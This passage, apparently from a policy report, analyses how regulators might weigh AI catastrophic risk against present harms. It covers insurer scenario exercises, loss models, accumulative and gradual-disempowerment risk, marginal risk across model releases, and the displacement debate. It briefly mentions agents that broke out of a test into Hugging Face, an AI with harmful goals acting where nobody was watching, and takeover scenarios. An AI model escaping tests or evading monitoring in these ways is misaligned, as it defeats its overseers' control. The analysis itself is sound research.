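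The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent for the second step. The Treasury asks insurers how much the bomb would cost them, but not how likely it is. The exercise therefore shows that underwriters can estimate the losses from an attack nobody has seen, but not that they can estimate its probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do.

### Drift and jumps

Carpenter and colleagues also describe the process mathematically. They divide losses into slow changes and sudden jumps:

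X(t) = μt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

X(t) is the running balance of gains and losses at time t. μt is a steady drift, and σw(t) adds small random movements. Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes so far. If catastrophes happen λ times a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss from them is λξ a year. For the attack on air traffic control, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a loss of $40 billion give an expected loss of $40 million a year.

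The underwriters estimate only the jumps. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out the drift, citing Taleb and Kolt for the view that regulators should focus on black swans. Steady harm, such as the refused loans, is part of the drift, so an agency that used only this process would not count it.

According to the model, analysts who don't speculate underestimate the risk. If such an analyst has probability π of noticing an imaginable disaster, the analyst's estimate falls short by (1 − π)λξ on average. With π at 25%, the analyst misses an average of $30 million of the attack's $40 million.

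But this formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, so its expected harm is $4 million. An analyst who ignores the attack underestimates the expected harm by $4 million, while one who believes an underwriter's figure of 1 in 1,000 overestimates it by $36 million. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightened underwriters could exaggerate, and hope that separating them from the storytellers will keep them sceptical. That helps only if the underwriters have some evidence to judge the stories by.

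The model also excludes the fattest tails, because it requires the average jump to be finite. For a power law, that means a tail exponent above 1, but the estimates for data breaches, cyber events, wars and epidemics were all below 1. The variance formulas require an exponent above 2.

The model also assumes that the jumps have a moment-generating function, which means that the average of e^(sZ) is finite for values of s around zero. Taken strictly, this assumption excludes every power law, because when s is positive, e^(sZ) grows faster than the probability of a large loss shrinks, making the average infinite.

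Carpenter and colleagues say their framework can deal with "massive extrema", and cite other researchers who have analysed them with similar models. Their own results hold only if the tails are thinner or losses have an upper limit. If the tail is very fat, the results depend heavily on where the underwriters set that limit.

### A federal exercise for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit developed the idea into a proposal. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls for the US government to run an annual exercise for AI like the one for terrorism. Congress created the terrorism insurance programme in 2002, and the Treasury has completed 11 data calls. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

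A government can get many more answers than a private organiser. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

Executives at AI companies are also planning for the political backlash that would follow an AI catastrophe, according to an Axios report relayed in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the assumptions in these private plans, whereas the government would publish the scenarios used in a federal exercise.

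Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, so a map of one area, such as Virginia, might not cover it, but they reply that insurers already have to consider similar damage from other causes. That is a reasonable answer about losses, since a power cut costs a factory the same whether or not attackers used AI to cause it.

The claim that underwriting would restrain exaggerated fears of AI is less convincing. In the terrorism exercise, the Treasury doesn't ask insurers how likely a scenario is, so they have no opportunity to call it unlikely. Without a question about probability, the AI version could produce a long list of frightening losses with no indication of which ones to worry about.

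The AI exercise would also have to count losses that insurers don't cover. The terrorism law requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism coverage, so their estimates include much of the damage. But many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, and an insurer with such an exclusion could truthfully report no losses from an AI disaster that ruined its customers. The government would need to ask about the total damage, including deaths and uninsured losses, which insurers know less about.

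### Events nobody imagines

Each new scenario identifies a disaster nobody had imagined, but nobody knows how many remain. Carpenter and colleagues derive a rule that an agency should keep developing scenarios as long as the next round is worth more than it costs. To apply the rule, the agency would have to guess the value of a scenario nobody has thought of yet.

An agency could estimate how many risk scenarios it has missed by using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams each write 50 scenarios and 25 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and all scenarios were equally easy to think of, each team found about half of them, so there would be about 100 in total and 25 on neither list. Real teams have read the same reports and seen the same films, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Even a correct count would not show how harmful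 the missing 25 were, and if the distribution of harm has a fat tail, one of them could do more damage than all the others together.

Writing scenarios can also make an agency overconfident. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who speculate may underestimate the dangers they have not thought of, while those who don't may assume those dangers are very large. Publishing the scenarios could also help attackers, and an AI system with harmful goals might read them and do something nobody was watching for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for that reason, but then fewer people could point out what was missing.

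## Small changes that add up to large risks

Every scenario in those exercises contains a distinct event, such as a bomb or a plane crash. But a catastrophe could also build up without one, from many small harms or from small increases in risk that nobody thinks worth stopping. A regulator that ignores small changes in order to concentrate on catastrophes may miss one that develops this way.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

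In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a badly chosen goal and destroys humanity in the process. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a large total.

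Her main scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

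Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Small errors in AI systems become large ones under the strain, and hospitals and communications begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

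This catastrophe still includes a sudden event, the attack on the grids, but the earlier harms determine how much damage it does, much as the trading losses described earlier depended on how many further sales each sale forced. A regulator could try to stop the attack or keep society sturdy enough to survive it. A sturdier society would also cope better with a solar storm or an ordinary war. But Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications, so her argument doesn't imply that every wrongly refused loan brings society closer to collapse.

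Harms that accumulate can also be hard to find. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of somebody who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so an inspector who checked the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, however, the answers may make it harder for the user to consider any other explanation. Li and colleagues note that the harm would be difficult to prove, since an isolated user may have turned to the assistant because they were already isolated.

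Kasirzadeh addresses the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption now spreads quickly, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a global collapse would be permanent.

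The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic, and wants monitoring systems that would detect when society is approaching a critical threshold. She leaves locating those thresholds to other research, so a regulator who accepted her argument would not yet know what level of distrust or unemployment should cause alarm.

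### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that might not need a trigger. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Voters and consumers influence them deliberately through elections and boycotts, but the rest of their influence is unplanned. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and the workers spend their wages on things they want. In the US, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

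Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might also depend less on its citizens, and one with automated police could suppress protests that human officers might have tolerated.

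Small changes can add up to a large risk without anyone intending it or any AI system seeking power. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to faster rivals, and a country that does so falls behind other countries. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, if the government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, people would come to depend on the government when it no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little influence. In the extreme one, they can't afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity.

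It is uncertain how permanent this would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. People already delegate many decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or put somebody else in charge, so heavy dependence on AI would not by itself meet this definition.

In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everybody would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, the income from AI would go to the people who owned the companies and computers. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a small number of owners and officials. He also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete until they lost control,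 when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that universal disempowerment by well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

For most people, though, losing their influence to a small elite would be almost as bad as losing it to machines. Owning shares also protects people less than doing work that employers need. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives on investments relies entirely on the government to enforce their property rights.

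The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but worry that votes would matter less once politicians relied on AI to write and carry out the laws, and once the state no longer needed voters' cooperation.

Another objection is that losing power may not be bad. When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on a forum, Matthew Barnett replied that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But aristocrats lost their power to other people, who left most of them with legal rights and a comfortable living. The comparison is reassuring only if those who gain power from AI would treat everyone else as well as the aristocrats were treated.

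Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh's account and this one for describing every feedback as making matters worse and society as moving towards disaster almost without opposition. But people notice what is happening and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

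Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair, since Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, and Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail. The loom-breakers also had little lasting effect. Jedlička himself thinks resistance could lead to serious conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists. His criticism is a reason to think either scenario is less likely to happen as written, but not that the future is much safer.

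For regulators, Davidson's most important argument is that dealing with a gradual danger can wait. People will understand it better once it begins, whereas it may be too late to respond to a sudden takeover. That would support concentrating on sudden events for now. But people might lose the power to respond to a gradual danger before they agree that they need to. A legislature could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what to do if, for example, labour's share of income fell from 60% to 50%. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking that share, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

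### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Small increases in the chance of a sudden disaster can also add up. Developers and researchers often judge a new AI model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to existing dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed this test for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Developers can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it.

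Their method has six steps. For the attack on air traffic control, an analyst would:

1. describe who might attack and how they would use the model;
2. estimate the risk of such an attack without the model;
3. list the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that the model makes the attack easier or more likely;
5. ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

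Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured the added risk. A study showing that a model gives dangerous information is weak evidence of added risk if a web search would find the same information. The method is a good defence against exaggeration, but as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes, it sets no exact criteria for the assessment. Two analysts could follow all six steps, agree that a model adds 10% to a risk, and still disagree about whether to release it.

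Suppose the yearly chance of the attack starts at 1 in 1,000, and 20 models come out one after another, each raising that chance by 10%. After all 20, the yearly chance is about 6.7 in 1,000, or 1.1^20 times what it was at the start.

| Models released | Yearly chance of the attack | Added by the latest model | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 10% | 61% |
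| 10 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 6.7 in 1,000 | 10% | 573% |

Over the 20 releases, expected harm rises from $40 million to $269 million a year, although no single release looks alarming to its reviewers. A regulator that objected only to increases above 50% would approve all 20 models if it compared each with the one before. If it compared each with the world before the first release, it would object to the fifth.

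Comparing each model with the last also makes the increase harder to measure. Suppose researchers ask volunteers to attempt a simulated attack, and 10% succeed with the old model and 11% with the new one. The researchers would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If they instead compared the twentieth model with no AI, and the success rates were 67% and 10%, groups of 20 would be enough.

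The example assumes that every model adds to the risk. If 20 companies released equally capable models, the first might add 10% and the rest almost nothing. Defences also improve, which is why Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change over time. If each of the 20 releases raised the risk by 10% and defenders then cut it by 10%, the risk would end up 18% lower than it began.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates risk measured against a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available, from risk measured against a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they mean. A company could therefore report a small marginal risk without telling readers whether the total risk is also small.

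The risk can also change after a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with strong reasoning skills. If people can bypass such a model's safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and users can weaken the safeguards further by retraining it. The framework therefore recommends a comparison at release and new tests whenever certain changes occur.

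The post-AI baseline is still right for some decisions. Once 19 of the 20 models are public, withholding the last one lowers the yearly chance of an attack only from 6.7 to 6.1 in 1,000, and its developer may reasonably think this reduction doesn't justify withholding it. But a regulator with power over all 20 developers could have prevented most of the increase, so it should also consider the total increase from all 20 models.

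### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some companies apply the same reasoning to their safeguards. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, several developers' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The idea is that an attacker would use the competitor's model instead. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general.

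OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may change.

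Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition applies to pausing rather than to any particular safeguard.

A framework can have much the same effect without mentioning competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a framework whose thresholds depend on how far a model could "uniquely enable" an attack, a description that matches Meta's 2025 framework. Once a rival's model can enable the same attack, the company could argue that its own model no longer does so uniquely.

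If every developer may match the weakest safeguards on the market, one careless company can lower the standard for all. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective slows this, but a company could keep that promise and still weaken its safeguards each time a rival did. An online essay, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that developers should agree not to build dangerous systems, instead of using one another's systems as an excuse. It adds that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk is not small. If together they created a 10% chance of disaster, the average share would be 1% to 3.3%.

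Marginal risk also influences which dangers companies plan for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk, rather than being only as effective as existing tools. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting effort, but companies could stop planning for a danger because earlier AI models have become the existing tools. The choice of baseline also matters outside the companies because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes, new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks.

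### Do small accidents warn of large ones?

If extreme events grow out of ordinary ones, a regulator could reduce both by counting and preventing small incidents. Factory safety managers have long relied on a version of this idea. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. People usually draw this as a pyramid. Heinrich thought accidents of different severity had the same causes, so preventing those at the bottom of the pyramid should also reduce those at the top.

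Later disasters gave safety experts reason to doubt this. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had wrongly taken declining injury rates as a sign that its US refineries were handling dangerous chemicals safely. Most refinery injuries are from accidents such as falls and cuts, and measures that prevent them, such as better boots, don't stop a tank from overflowing.

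Suppose a factory has 280 falls and 20 chemical leaks a year. One fall in 10,000 kills somebody, and so does one leak in 100. Better floors halve the falls, so total accidents drop by 47%. Expected deaths drop by only 6%, because leaks cause most of the deaths. If the factory had halved the leaks instead, accidents would have fallen by 3% and expected deaths by 44%.

Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. A chatbot that invents a refund policy has almost nothing in common with an attacker who sabotages air traffic control, so fewer invented policies would not mean a lower risk of sabotage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are more informative, because agents that escape from a test could also reach a more dangerous target. Shared causes matter here, as they do with Wentworth's fires, so regulators should sort incidents by cause and pay most attention to failures that could have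 done far more damage in a different setting.

### Watching events and watching trends

A regulator that looks only for single disasters would miss harms that no system causes alone. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Hugo Paz (2025) criticises rules that assign each AI system to a risk category separately. A system that is harmless alone can become dangerous as part of a larger process. For example, a regulator might correctly approve a loan-screening model for each of 1,000 banks without noticing that they had all bought the same one. Companies may also split up or rename their products to stay out of the strictest category. Paz wants regulators to study how systems interact and to simulate new rules before adopting them, though he does not test whether this would work better.

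Such a regulator would also inspect the wrong things. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that if people lose influence because AI takes their jobs, much of the risk has to be managed after companies deploy the models. Governments would have to manage how AI enters the economy and make sure people could still meet their needs. Testing a model for dangerous skills before release would not help with that.

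A regulator that watched only trends would miss sudden jumps, such as the CrowdStrike failure, which came after similar updates had worked. A new model could likewise enable an attack that no earlier model could help with, multiplying the risk by 6.7 in one release instead of over 20 releases. Trends are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker will do next.

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, along with separate bodies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find. A regulator that reviews new models could start more simply, by recording both the increase in risk from each release and the total increase since a fixed date. The estimates would be rough, and the regulator would need the authority to refuse the fifth model even if that model added only 10% to the risk.

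## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms

Reviewing every new model takes staff, money and political attention that a government could otherwise devote to harms AI is already causing. Many critics think worrying about catastrophe has drawn attention and resources away from those harms for years. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next month the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already asked readers to focus on present problems instead of science fiction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a later warning from a House of Lords committee that apocalyptic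 fears must not distract policymakers.

Critics often combine three claims. Talk of catastrophe may distract the public, divert regulators' money and staff, and give more power to the companies that describe the danger. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Public attention

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that catastrophe "sells too well". A biased algorithm or a leak of private data looks trivial next to the end of humanity. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that people have limited attention and copy one another when deciding what to worry about.

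People's attention is limited, but that doesn't show that attention to AI catastrophes is taken from other AI harms. Someone who reads about an AI catastrophe might think less about an unrelated subject such as football, or might start to worry about everything AI does.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all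 the texts would have the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the third, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

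One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from no change, and its margin of error extends only to a fall of about 0.2 points. So if such headlines make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

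Reading five headlines once differs from living through years of news coverage. By 2024 the control group had also been exposed to a year of such coverage, so any lasting effect might already have been present in every group. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Some campaigners have nearly the opposite worry, that talk of extinction fails to hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for groups that want more public pressure for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to run the test. Like Hoes and Gilardi, they found that people cared most about harms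 close to their own lives.

### Regulators' money and staff

Survey participants can become more worried about catastrophe without becoming less worried about biased lending. But if an agency with ten specialists moves two of them to the attack on air traffic control, it has two fewer for the loans, even if public opinion doesn't change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

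One way to look for such a shift is to count how many government documents address each risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never became law. A language model sorted them by the risks they mention. The last column of the table shows how many documents set out specific measures against a risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

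| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

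The neglected risks include both speculative and present ones, which suggests that attention to catastrophe has not displaced attention to ordinary harms. AI with conflicting goals, the danger behind most talk of extinction, appears in about as few documents as environmental harm. Dangerous capabilities do appear in more documents than discrimination, but in fewer than privacy or fraud.

Banks seem to get little attention. The experts in the Delphi study rated finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mention the sector, compared with 415 for national security. However, the collection leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, and those already regulate lending heavily. Also, not all the documents about national security are about catastrophe.

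The counts have other weaknesses. A narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same collection, warns that the language model misapplied one category, "governance failure", so badly that the category's count is unreliable. Most importantly, Hung and colleagues give one total for six years, which does not show whether attention to discrimination fell after 2023, when fear of extinction became prominent.

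*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that present harms have kept receiving attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on present harms continued to receive grants. However, the search and funding evidence dates from 2023, probably too early for grant-makers to have changed their plans.

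Governments' interest in catastrophe has both risen and fallen. International meetings in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on AI safety, but Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* says policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. It supports this shift, arguing that limited resources should go mainly to more urgent problems. The break-ins of 2026 may have reversed the trend.

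None of these sources measures displacement. Direct evidence would be the number of people at an agency who worked on bias before and after it set up a team for catastrophic risk. The second claim is plausible for any agency with a fixed budget, but without such figures, these sources do not establish that displacement has happened.

### Companies' power

Critics disagree about how companies benefit from fear of AI. According to the *Nature* editorial, talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. An article in *Scientific American* criticises the "toothless voluntary commitments" that executives made in the summer of 2023, when they met President Biden. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists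 who also accuse technology leaders of monopolising the discussion.

The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* suggests instead that established companies may want frightened governments to regulate because competitors can copy their technology. A company could want both if the rules were light enough for it to afford but too expensive for newcomers. But critics need to say which they mean, since strict laws that the big companies opposed would be evidence against either version.

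Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, after people saw what the product could do. They add that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco companies did. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not a neutral source on this dispute.

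The comparison with tobacco helps explain why rich companies have influence, but AI executives, unlike tobacco executives, describe the danger themselves, and some may believe what they say. Whatever the executives' motives, a minister who fears a catastrophe and has no experts will have to ask the companies for advice. Governments could reduce this dependence by hiring their own specialists and consulting people outside the industry, which critics of the companies also want.

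Motives are also a poor guide to whether a danger is real. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, criticises the *Nature* editors for questioning the motives of scientists whose warnings they were not qualified to dismiss. He compares the warnings with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because they feared that cold weather would damage the rubber seals in its rockets. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

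Price's general rule from such cases is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For AI that might threaten the whole species, he suggests a very crude standard taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. That standard is hard to apply because nobody knows what would count as one flight for AI. The rule is a good reason to investigate an unlikely catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the investigators should get eight of the ten specialists instead of two.

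### Who bears the harm

Another objection is that comparing expected harm ignores who is harmed and how the losses are distributed. This would remain true even if nobody were distracted and no company gained power. The people who suffer ordinary harm from AI are alive now, and many were already disadvantaged. The borrowers whom the bank wrongly turns down can be identified. The comparison counts only their combined loss of $20 million a year, which would be the same if 20,000 people each lost $1,000 once or if 1,000 people each lost $1,000 twenty times, at one bank after another.

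Kaminski (2023) argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that the neglect of present harms begins when lawmakers treat harms as risks. Risk analysts usually consider a whole population, and averages hide the people who differ from them. In the past, analysts often judged acceptable risk by the effect on an average adult white man, so a rule could look safe while leaving other people exposed. Analysts may also dismiss a terrible harm to a few people because society as a whole benefits.

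Kaminski also thinks risk regulation favours whatever regulators can count. They can count stolen identities more easily than measure a loss of dignity. Fairness is even harder to measure, because people disagree about whether it means treating everybody the same or taking existing disadvantages into account. If a regulator asks engineers to set a numerical limit for unfairness, the engineers will settle this political question in what looks like technical work. Risk regulation also tends to assume that people will use a technology once it is safe enough, and it often doesn't compensate the people it fails to protect.

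The preference for countable harms that Kaminski describes can lead regulators to neglect catastrophes as well as insults to people's dignity. An agency can count refused loans if it can inspect the bank's records, but it can't count attacks that have never happened. Kaminski cites a complaint that the US nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk.

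The objection about poverty is easier to include in a calculation. If η is 2, as assumed earlier, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone who lives on half the average. If all the refused borrowers were that poor, their losses would count as $80 million a year instead of $20 million. That is twice the expected harm of the attack on air traffic control when its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, so the loans would take priority.

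A weight of this kind can't capture everything that is wrong with discrimination. A bank that refuses somebody a loan because of their race wrongs that person, and the wrong is no smaller because other people face a greater danger. This is a good reason for lawmakers to give people enforceable rights, which they keep however an agency divides its staff. But a right to equal treatment is of little use to borrowers if nobody at the agency has time to inspect the bank.

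Fairness can also be an argument for paying attention to catastrophe. The 4,000 people who might die in the attack would be just as real as the borrowers, and the only reason we can't name them is that the attack hasn't happened. A catastrophe could also harm disadvantaged people. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* quotes Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a participant in the Delphi study, as saying experts agreed that the groups most vulnerable to AI risks were also the least responsible for them.

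The paper on the Global Digital Compact applies the objection to whole countries. It says governments should not entirely play down existential risk, but questions why wealthy people in rich countries should decide that it matters most. It predicts that misinformation will do much more damage in the global South, and notes that Kenya had misinformation wars before today's language models existed. A regulator in Nairobi might reasonably choose different priorities from one in Washington, even with the same evidence.

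### Where the next specialist should go

An agency that wants to prevent as much harm as possible should assign each extra unit of effort, such as one more specialist, to the problem where it would prevent the most harm. Suppose ordinary AI harm costs a country $10 billion a year, a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, and one unit of effort would remove 1% of the expected harm from either. These figures are invented, like those for the loans and the attack.

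| Problem | Expected harm per year | Harm prevented by one unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $500 million |

The two problems tie when the catastrophe's yearly chance is 1 in 500, and the catastrophe comes first only if its chance is higher. A fat tail alone therefore doesn't determine which problem should come first.

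The comparison depends as much on the assumed 1% reduction in harm as on the probability of catastrophe. If a specialist could remove only 0.1% of the catastrophe's expected harm, the figure for a 1 in 100 chance would drop from $500 million to $50 million, and ordinary harm would come first again. The agency can check its estimate for the loans by comparing wrongful refusals before and after an inspection, but it has no such check for the catastrophe and could fund useless work on it for years without finding out.

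Each problem also gets harder as people solve the easy parts. Suppose the first specialist removes 1% of a problem's expected harm, the second removes half as much as the first, the third removes a third as much as the first, and so on. With ten specialists and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the best division is nine for the catastrophe and one for ordinary harm. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is three for the catastrophe and seven for ordinary harm. If the agency uses the 1 in 100 chance but gives ordinary harm four times the weight because the victims are poor, the best division is six for the catastrophe and four for ordinary harm.

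In each of these cases, both problems get some of the ten specialists. The strong version of the argument, which puts extreme events first, could still be right that most of the specialists should work on those events. But an agency that assigned everyone to one problem would usually miss ways to reduce the other that take little staff time.

### Measures that serve both aims and measures that compete

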